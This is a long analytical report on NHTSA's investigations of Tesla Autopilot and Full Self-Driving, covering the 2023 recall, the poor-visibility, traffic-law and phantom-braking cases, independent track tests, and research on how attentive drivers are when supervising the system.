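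Autopilot also discouraged drivers from adjusting the steering themselves. It resisted their input and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. In the other systems NHTSA tested, a driver could steer around a pothole, for instance, and lane centring would pause and then resume by itself. The agency also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, while competitors preferred words such as "assist" and "team".

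NHTSA did not base this judgment about design on a simple comparison of crash counts. Most of the other companies it asked learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, whereas many Teslas report them automatically. Tesla could therefore have more reported crashes even if its cars were no more dangerous. The agency gave no scores for the competing systems, which makes its ranking hard to check, but an independent test by Consumer Reports supports the point about driver monitoring. Before the recall, only General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise passed, according to InsideEVs. The Teslas gave no warnings when drivers looked away from the road, as long as their hands stayed on the wheel.

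Tesla and NHTSA met repeatedly between 16 October and 4 December 2023, and on 5 December Tesla decided on a voluntary recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla did concede that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and it listed 100% of the recalled cars as having this defect.

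Tesla has repeatedly described Autopilot as a system for fully attentive drivers (Insurance Journal, 2024). Tesla can fairly cite this when a driver defeats the checks with a weight on the wheel, but it is a poor response to the emergency-vehicle crashes, in which drivers had their hands on the wheel and most had received no recent alert. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

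### What the recall changed

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023, and Tesla began sending out the update on or shortly after 12 December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull. With it on, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
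| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers lose attention during the drive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

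The update let drivers keep using Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic, although Tesla stated in the recall report that it had designed the basic feature for controlled-access highways. A driver could still have used Autosteer at the site of the Warrenton crash and would have faced stricter checks only near traffic controls.

Four of the five changes make alerts stricter or more visible, or increase the penalty for ignoring them. These changes help with drivers who trigger alerts, but many drivers in NHTSA's investigation had triggered none. The update could affect those drivers only if the closer monitoring caught inattention that the old checks had missed. Mary "Missy" Cummings, a professor and former US Navy pilot, doubted that Tesla would go beyond what regulators required, according to Daily Maverick's *Tesla critics say the Autopilot recall fixes don’t go far enough* (2023).

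### Did the recall work?

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives 20 crashes of updated cars as one reason for the query. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental cancellation of Autosteer, so all three patterns had continued after the update.

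Those crashes show that the update did not fully solve the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall began would be fewer than five a month, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The later count was preliminary and included only cars known to have the update, which Tesla had sent out in stages. A proper comparison requires the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures by week, along with the number of warnings and suspensions.

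The agency's other reasons concerned the update itself. Owners of recalled cars had to find the single-pull setting in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The setting therefore didn't help owners who had never heard of it, and they might be the ones likely to think mistakenly that Autosteer was still on. Tesla had also since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring.

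NHTSA also asked why the recall did not include two updates that Tesla had released separately, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes.

NHTSA tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Consumer Reports found a similar weakness. With the camera covered and one hand resting on the wheel, its test car neither limited Autopilot nor told the driver to pay attention, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*. Kelly Funkhouser, who works on vehicle technology at Consumer Reports, said a driver holding the wheel could be asleep and get no warning. The organisation called on NHTSA to revisit the recall immediately.

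The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got a slightly different result when he put a smiley-face sticker over the lens. Autosteer still switched on, but the car gave more warnings about keeping hands on the wheel, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023). The results are compatible because, with the camera blocked, the car apparently relies on steering force and prompts the driver for it more often, but a hand on the wheel is enough to pass the check.

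These tests show that Tesla could have prevented Autosteer from engaging when the camera was blocked, but chose not to. They are also relevant to older Teslas without a cabin camera, in which steering force is the main check. They do not measure how often the updated checks fail in normal use, because few drivers are likely to put a sticker over the camera.

Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (January 2026). This figure measures only installation. The data that could show whether drivers became more attentive is not public because Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In August 2024, NHTSA gave Tesla until 4 September to send the attachments to its answer about the updates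 outside the recall (NHTSA, 2024).

The recall query was probably still open in early December 2026, since there is no known closing notice. CBT News's report on the FSD investigation that began in October 2025 listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems already under investigation. More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA has published no finding on whether the recall fixed the defect.

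## The federal investigations of perception errors

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation was mainly about drivers who had stopped supervising. The agency has also investigated errors by the software itself, in two cases that are still open and one that it closed in 2026. Tesla also recalled FSD Beta in 2023 over its behaviour at junctions and its response to speed limits.

| Case | Suspected problem | Cars covered | Status in early December 2026 |
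|---|---|---|---|
| PE24031, now EA26002 | FSD fails to detect that its cameras are impaired and to warn the driver | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis, no finding published |
| PE25012 | FSD breaks traffic laws | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation, no finding published |
| PE22002 | Cars brake for no visible reason | 695,000 | Closed on 29 June 2026 without a recall |
| Recall 23V085 | FSD Beta behaves unsafely at junctions and when speed limits change | 362,758 | Recalled in February 2023, with a software update |

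### What degradation detection should do

NHTSA opened the poor-visibility case on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car on FSD drove into conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

The agency first asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility in general. By March 2026 it had narrowed the suspected defect to degradation detection, the function that should recognise when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. No camera works well in dense fog, so it is not surprising if the software fails to detect a car there, but a driver who gets no warning may not realise that it has stopped detecting traffic.

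When a car on FSD comes over a hill at 65 mph and meets low sun, the software has to detect that part of the image is washed out, determine whether this matters, and alert the driver. It also has to keep driving, slow down or hand over control. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla how long these steps take. If detecting the glare and issuing the alert take one second each, the car travels 58 metres before the driver is alerted. Reacting and braking hard then take about 104 metres. The driver can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle only if it was at least 160 metres away when the glare began.

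The letter excludes conditions that the car can itself compensate for, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on. The case is therefore unlikely to reveal much about how well FSD detects pedestrians on a clear night.

Tesla's detection software has had at least two versions, which NHTSA calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, the agency wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used in training, how often the software was right or wrong, and where Tesla set the cutoff for a warning.

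A lower cutoff catches more dangerous conditions but also causes more false alarms. In a hypothetical 10,000 minutes of driving, visibility might be dangerously poor in ten. With a low cutoff, the software might catch nine of those ten minutes but also give a false alarm in 1% of the others, or about 100 times. With a higher cutoff, it might give only ten false alarms but catch six of the ten dangerous minutes. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the first version, while the second would give them no warning in four of the ten dangerous minutes.

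In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have wanted to make frequent false alarms less annoying. The change is hard to reconcile with the driver's duty to watch the road, because a driver who is doing so, perhaps in sun glare, can easily miss a silent yellow message.

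### Nine crashes and a death at Rimrock

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian and one that caused an injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

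The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla submitted its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The dates suggest that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA does not draw that conclusion. The agency has not published a second-by-second account like those in the NTSB's reports on the Autopilot crashes, so the public record does not show when the pedestrian came into view or how the driver responded.

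Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Newsday (2026) reported that Tesla told regulators the update would have prevented those three, a stronger claim than the one NHTSA recorded. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, for example by giving the driver time to brake from 60 mph to 40. Even if the update had prevented all three, the other six crashes would still have happened.

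In March 2026, almost 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. When it opened the engineering analysis, the agency wrote that its concerns also covered the updated version and that it planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, though NHTSA does not say how many. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the warning was late or missing. The two failures can easily happen together because the software uses the same cameras to detect traffic and to judge whether visibility is good enough.

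A vehicle that the software detects and then loses should be easier to handle than one it never detected. A car that was 60 metres ahead a moment ago cannot simply have disappeared, so its sudden loss could trigger a warning. If the software never detected the car, a warning could be based only on the quality of the image.

There may be more such crashes than NHTSA has found. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. For instance, an engineer searching for visibility crashes might miss one that happened in a dust storm if nobody had labelled it as a visibility problem.

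NHTSA is also auditing late crash reports. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (NHTSA, 2025) describes numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. According to NHTSA, Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. Because of these delays, the nine crashes are best treated as a minimum. In the July letter, NHTSA also asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help it calculate a crash rate.

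### Radar, photon counting and promises about fog

Tesla's earlier submissions included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception, and has demanded related emails, meeting notes and test records. Electrek (2026) considered this the most striking request in the letter. The title suggests that someone at Tesla had found cases where radar helped. But the document is not public, and it could be anything from notes on a few clips to a systematic comparison.

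The agency is also asking about direct photon counting, which Musk had presented as a solution to glare. It wants Tesla's test results, a list of the hardware and software versions that use the method, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

Drivers may have misunderstood these limits partly because of what Tesla told them. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk responded to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Neither statement fits the manual's warnings about fog and direct sun. A driver who believed Musk's reply would have little reason to take over when the sun came into view.

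Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests for information. The agency then extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and individual crashes, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

Even complete answers from Tesla to NHTSA may not become public. Tesla asked the agency to keep an earlier submission confidential, partly because it contained the company's analysis of a crash and of how effective FSD is. Another reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs from competitors, but the confidentiality keeps owners from learning how often the warnings fail.

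### From the 2023 recall to the traffic-law investigation

Poor visibility can't explain every error. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta because of four behaviours:

- driving through some junctions on a yellow light that had been showing for a while;
- not stopping fully, or for long enough, at some stop signs;
- responding inadequately to changes in the speed limit;
- going straight on from some turn-only lanes.

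Most of these problems were probably not perception errors. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction may still have detected the sign. The speed-limit problem is less clear, because the software could have misread a sign or been slow to act on it.

The traffic-law investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 is wider. It started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA sorted the reports by behaviour:

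| Behaviour | Owner complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or showing the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows overlap because some owners complained of more than one behaviour. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries.

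The 11 reports of improper lane use include a behaviour covered by the 2023 recall. Tesla had since replaced FSD's city-street software with an end-to-end network, and a fix to the old code would not automatically apply to it. Engineers would have to train the new network to behave correctly and then check that each later version still did. A recall notice marked "remedied" describes the software at that time, so it is limited evidence that a network Tesla retrains several times a year still behaves correctly.

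Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there.

The repetition makes a random mistake less likely. Something about the place, such as the position of the signals, the road layout or a map error, may have misled the software each time. The public account does not include what Tesla changed. If it corrected a map entry, the junction at Joppa may now be safe while a similar one elsewhere is not. Retraining the network to interpret that kind of layout could help at both.

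### Misreading a light or driving through it

Engineers may need better training examples of traffic lights if a car misread a red light, and better examples of waiting if it detected the red light but didn't stop. The difference also matters to the driver, because a driver who checks the screen may be falsely reassured if it shows a green light when the real one is red.

The public reports seldom show whether the software misread the signal or read it correctly and drove through anyway. The best evidence of misreading is complaints that the screen showed the wrong signal. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely before it entered the junction. This makes it unlikely that the software missed the red light throughout, but the car might have stopped for a vehicle ahead, or later responded to a green arrow for the next lane. Reports of a car that drove through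 a red light without stopping fit either explanation.

Tesla's logs could narrow this down. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025, the agency asks for a timeline of every alleged or confirmed crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how the software classified the signal, whether that agreed with the map, what the car planned to do and what it showed the driver. For a car that ran a red light, the entries might point to different errors:

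| Signal in the log | Planned movement | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive through | Missed detection |
| Green | Drive through | Misclassification |
| Red for this lane, green for the next | Drive through | Applying the wrong lane's signal, or ignoring the right one |
| Red | Drive through | Wrong action after a correct reading |

An end-to-end network's traffic-light output may not determine how the car drives, so an engineer would still have to test the explanation, for example by replaying the scene with the light altered. If the car still drives off when the light is much clearer, poor detection is probably not the cause.

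In a wrong-way incident, a car that crosses a double yellow line may have failed to detect the line, or may have detected it and crossed to get around something. NHTSA is therefore also asking how the software classified lane markings and wrong-way signs.

### When a manoeuvre forestalls supervision

NHTSA's central question in this case is whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall" supervision, leaving even an attentive driver too little time to act.

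Whether the driver can brake in time depends heavily on the manoeuvre. If a car pulls away from a red light at 2 metres per second squared and the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car stops after about three metres, which is often soon enough to keep it out of crossing traffic.

A car that approaches a red light at 45 mph without slowing is much harder to supervise. To stop comfortably, it should begin braking about 67 metres before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 59 metres to stop. That leaves the driver eight metres, or 0.4 seconds, to notice that the car has not started braking and decide to intervene. A driver who waits one second to see whether the car will brake will cross the line.

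A sudden move into an opposing lane can leave the driver even less time to correct it. If the Tesla and an oncoming car are each travelling at 45 mph and are 100 metres apart, they meet in 2.5 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has one second left to steer back. Some of the reports describe such lane changes with little notice or opportunity to intervene.

Showing the driver the car's plan early would help in both cases. If the screen clearly showed, 100 metres from a red light, that the car was going to continue, the driver could brake in time. Several owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. But a display can't solve the whole problem, because drivers also have to watch the road, and if the software misreads a red light, the screen will show the car's plan as normal.

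Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene, according to a news story reposted by the Canadian privacy association FIPA. But NHTSA has asked the company to assess whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash.

### Tesla's replies and later crashes

Tesla released an FSD update in the week the traffic-law case became public and did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Carrier Management (2025). By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, along with 14 crash reports and four media reports. The story that FIPA reposted compared the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, which also included crash and media reports. Publicity about the investigation may have encouraged some owners to file complaints, so the increase does not show that FSD was getting worse.

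NHTSA extended Tesla's original deadline of 19 January 2026 several times. In January, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). Tesla was reviewing them to find out which were relevant, so the figure is not a count of violations.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the last known extension, gave Tesla until 17 April to finish supplying the crash timelines. Where the agreed data was not available, Tesla was to write a narrative instead, so NHTSA may never learn whether the software misread the signal in those crashes.

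There is no known notice closing the case or upgrading it to an engineering analysis. Meanwhile, other crashes have raised similar questions. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that Autopilot or FSD was engaged. FSD is designed to stop at stop signs but basic Autosteer is not, so if the car was on Autosteer, it may not have missed anything it was designed to handle.

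In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found a similar limitation in three other cases. The federal records showed that driver assistance was engaged, but redactions made it unclear what the software had done. These deaths are a reason to investigate, but they cannot be counted as perception errors without more evidence.

### Phantom braking and the 695,000-car case

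NHTSA opened PE22002, an investigation into unexpected braking, on 16 February 2022. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency closed it on 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported.

Owners said their cars had braked suddenly while using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD with nothing in the lane ahead. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021, 314 when it opened the case and 758 by May 2022. The final count was far larger because it included Tesla's own records. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA reported 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or about one for every 27 cars.

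A typical car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is like lifting off the accelerator in an electric car, while losing 20 mph in one second is close to an emergency stop. Many owners described sunshine and shadows on the road, which fits a false detection, although no one can establish from a complaint what the software detected.

NHTSA closed the case because it concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low. It found no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a stop, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Reports had also become rare, falling from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

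The absence of collisions in 25,900 incidents is strong evidence that such incidents rarely cause them. The true rate is unlikely to be above about one collision in 8,600 incidents, provided that owners reported crashes at least as readily as incidents that only frightened them. A calculation for the car behind also supports NHTSA. If a Tesla loses 20 mph and the following driver brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a two-second gap is 63 metres, which leaves the following driver in little danger, but a half-second gap is only 16 metres, which leaves almost no margin.

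The fall in complaints is weaker evidence that Tesla fixed the problem. The two updates Tesla released in February and March 2022 to address unexpected braking may well have helped. But NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around the time of publicity, including news of the investigation. Owners may also have stopped reporting something they had got used to. The agency stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and the case did not cover cars from model years after 2022.

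The case also complicates Tesla's argument that radar caused false braking, because complaints began to climb in November 2021, a few months after the company started removing radar from its cars. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the change to cameras alone. This shows that camera-only cars also had false detections, though it does not prove that the older cars braked falsely less often.

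Tesla could make phantom braking rarer by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes. But in glare or fog, the evidence for a real stopped car may also be weak, so the same change could cause missed detections. In its July letter on poor visibility, NHTSA requested details of every update since April 2023 that reduced phantom braking in such conditions, including its effect on missed detections. Tesla's full answer was due on 23 September, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published the figures.

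## Controlled tests of cars and drivers

Outsiders can test the cars on a track and film people in the cabin while the software drives, which lets them measure some of what Tesla has not published. Most published tests of Teslas involved Autopilot, so they apply only partly to FSD.

### The tests the Model Y passed

On 7 May 2026 NHTSA announced that the 2026 Model Y was the first model to pass its new driver-assistance tests. The result applies to cars built on or after 12 November 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* lists eight pass-or-fail tests, four of them new:

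| Test | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (new) | Brake for a person in its path |
| Lane keeping assistance (new) | Steer back when it drifts out of its lane |
| Blind spot warning (new) | Warn of a vehicle the driver may not see alongside |
| Blind spot intervention (new) | Act to prevent a lane change into that vehicle |
| Forward collision warning | Warn of a likely crash ahead |
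| Crash imminent braking | Brake for a vehicle ahead when the driver does not |
| Dynamic brake support | Brake harder when the driver brakes too gently |
| Lane departure warning | Warn when the car leaves its lane |

All eight functions assist a human driver. None of the tests requires FSD to obey a traffic light, follow a route or turn across traffic, so the result does not settle the red-light complaints or the poor-visibility case, which Shepardson noted was still open. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* credited Tesla with passing all eight tests but noted that they cover the basics. NHTSA did not name any model that had failed, so the Model Y may have been first partly because of the order in which the agency tested cars.

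Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that front crash prevention has halved front-to-rear collisions. The article draws on a visit to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Jessica Jermakian, who leads its vehicle research, said the institute's data show no such benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The Model Y therefore did well on functions that are more likely than Autopilot's convenience features to prevent a crash, and that owners get without subscribing to FSD.

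IIHS reached a similar result in its own tests. In September 2026 it gave the 2026–27 Model Y its highest award, for protecting people in a crash and for braking to avoid vehicles and pedestrians (IIHS, *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026). The award does not cover how well the car keeps its driver attentive while the software steers.

### How the cars keep drivers involved

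IIHS separately rates the safeguards that Level 2 systems use to keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. Its first ratings, in March 2024, covered 14 systems from nine manufacturers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's.

The engineers blocked the cabin camera, covered the driver's face, had the driver look down, and took the driver's hands off the wheel. They then recorded whether the system refused to switch on or gave an alert. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes these tests, and IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gives the scores:

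| Area | Main requirements | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Check both gaze and hands | Poor | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and add a third or start slowing before 20 | Poor | Acceptable |
| Emergency procedures | Start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | Acceptable | Acceptable |
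| Lane changes | Leave the driver to start or confirm them | Good | Poor |
| Restarting after a stop | Restart only if the driver is looking at the road and the stop was under two minutes | Poor | Poor |
| Shared steering | Keep lane centring on when the driver adjusts the steering | Poor | Poor |
| Safety features | Work only with seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | Poor | Poor |

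IIHS tested a Model 3 with software from before the December 2023 recall, and before the cabin camera became FSD's main check on attention. The scores for monitoring and reminders may be out of date, but no newer safeguards rating for a Tesla is known. FSD's lane-change score is less likely to have improved, because changing lanes without the driver's confirmation is a feature Tesla sells. IIHS argues that drivers stay involved in the driving when they have to confirm each lane change.

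A poor safeguards rating does not mean that a system steers or brakes badly. Some manufacturers say they never offered these systems as safety equipment. In Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), General Motors described Super Cruise, one of the two systems rated marginal, as an enhancement to the driving experience.

In 2020 Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, gave the Model 3's Autopilot 87 out of 100 for assistance and 95 for its safety backup, but only 36 for keeping the driver engaged. The overall score was the backup score plus the lower of the other two, so the car got 131 out of 200, or "moderate", and better steering would not have raised its score. These results are consistent with NHTSA's later criticism that Autopilot combined capable assistance with weak monitoring. However, they apply to a car that still had radar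 and checked the driver's attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel.

### Three Model 3s with different results

A test of one car may not describe another of the same model. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, borrowed three 2018 Model 3s through a car-sharing service in North Carolina and put each through four tests. They counted a car's behaviour as unsafe if it would probably have caused harm with a distracted driver:

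| Test | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on a highway at 70 mph | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Autopilot at mock roadworks, 25 mph | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Drifting out of the lane on cruise control, 35 mph | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Autopilot on sharp curves without lane markings, 35 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highway percentages are shares of the periods between steering-wheel reminders, and the others are shares of runs. On the highway, car 2 swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. At the mock roadworks, a painted yellow line marked a path away from a row of traffic cones. Cars 1 and 3 each avoided the cones in all ten runs, while car 2 steered towards them in all ten. The driver got no alert in 14 of the 30 runs.

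In the drifting test, the driver nudged the wheel so the car headed out of its lane, and emergency lane-keeping should have steered it back. In half the usable runs, the car neither steered nor gave an alert.

The car did best in the curve test. In all 30 runs, it stayed under control without lane markings and stopped safely after the driver ignored its alerts. But in ten runs, the first alert came only after about 24 seconds, or about 380 metres into the curves. According to the Tesla documentation that the researchers used, the alert should come within 0.4 seconds of the markings disappearing.

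The researchers could not establish why car 2 did so badly. The cars ran different software versions, and car 2 also had a newer driving computer and all-wheel drive. It had received an update the evening before testing began. Its owner had noticed similar trouble with earlier software during the first hour or two after fast charging.

Car 2 failed all ten runs at the roadworks, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, but three cars are too few to show how common such cars are. If the three were a random sample, one bad car would mean the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The study is better evidence that testers should use several cars and repeat their tests after updates. NHTSA's Model Y announcement gives a build date but no software version, although Tesla can change the braking software at any time.

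### Foam cars and a painted wall

A pass-or-fail result can hide a large difference in harm. In May 2022 the American motoring organisation AAA (2022) published tests of a Tesla, a Hyundai and a Subaru. None avoided a foam car coming towards it, but the Tesla on Autopilot slowed to walking speed before the impact, according to Carrier Management (2022). If two real cars were approaching each other at 40 mph each, slowing one to 3 mph would cut the closing speed from 80 mph to 43, making the crash much less violent, though still serious.

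In a larger and more recent comparison in July 2025, the Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi put 36 models through staged hazards. A Tesla Model 3 and a Model X each passed five of six motorway scenarios, the best result. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the scores do not measure how often the systems fail in ordinary driving. They are evidence that Tesla's system was competitive, and that even the best systems tested still needed a driver.

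The best-known recent demonstration was less informative about Tesla's current software. In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Model Y towards a child-sized dummy, and then towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla stopped for the dummy in clear conditions and in front of bright lights, but hit it in thick artificial fog and in a heavy spray of water. It also drove through the wall. A second car, fitted with lidar, stopped in every test.

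Rober had used Autopilot in this test, on a car with an older driving computer, though many viewers thought he was testing Full Self-Driving (FSD). Another YouTube presenter, Kyle Paul, soon built a similar wall and tried FSD. A Model Y with Hardware 3 did not stop for it, while a Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and newer software did. Neither man compared the systems under matched conditions, so Paul's result does not show whether the Cybertruck stopped because of its better computer or its newer software.

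Rober's wall still demonstrates a limit of judging distance from images. A camera-based system can mistake a convincing picture of an empty road for a real one, whereas a laser pulse bounces off the wall whatever is painted on it. The fog and water runs matter more, because drivers don't encounter painted walls on real roads. The sensible response in those runs was to slow down before visibility disappeared, and the Tesla did not slow enough. Rober did not test an unaided human driver in the same fog, so the video can't show that the Tesla was worse than a person.

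### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

A driver supervising Autopilot or FSD has little to do until something goes wrong, and people are bad at this kind of task. Bauchwitz and Cummings summarise earlier research in which operators with a low workload became bored and less alert. Their attention did not always recover when the automation switched off and they needed to be alert.

When errors are rare, drivers can also come to believe that looking away is safe. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 2,000 miles, and its driver looks away 5% of the time. The driver will be looking away during a mistake only once every 40,000 miles on average, or about every three years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Until that happens, the driver can look at a phone without consequence and has good reason to feel safe.

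A better system can make driver supervision worse. If mistakes became 25 times rarer, to one every 50,000 miles, a driver who stopped watching in response would catch none of them, and the rate of uncaught mistakes would be hardly better than before. Real drivers may not relax that much, but the example shows why crashes may not fall in proportion to errors.

The name "Autopilot" can lead drivers to trust the system before they have used it. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. The survey measured people's assumptions, not Tesla owners' behavior. Regulators and courts have since considered whether Tesla's names mislead buyers.

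The name is only one influence. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 42% of Autopilot users and 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users of both systems and of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*.

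One driver interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reported going 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another was comfortable looking away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email, but also admitted reading a newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda, so Autopilot may attract some drivers who were already inattentive. Interviews can't show how common such behaviour is, and owners who volunteer may not be typical. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which also used interviews with Autopilot and FSD Beta users, 91% of respondents were men.

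### Where drivers look

With cameras in the cabin, researchers don't have to rely on what drivers say. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions on which drivers chose to switch off Autopilot on the highway. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time before switching it off than afterwards. Of their glances down or at the centre screen that were unrelated to driving, 22% lasted more than two seconds.

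CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* gives the comparable figure for manual driving as about 4%, although it describes this as a share of drivers rather than of glances. The drivers also did not make up for the extra time looking away by watching the road for longer between glances.

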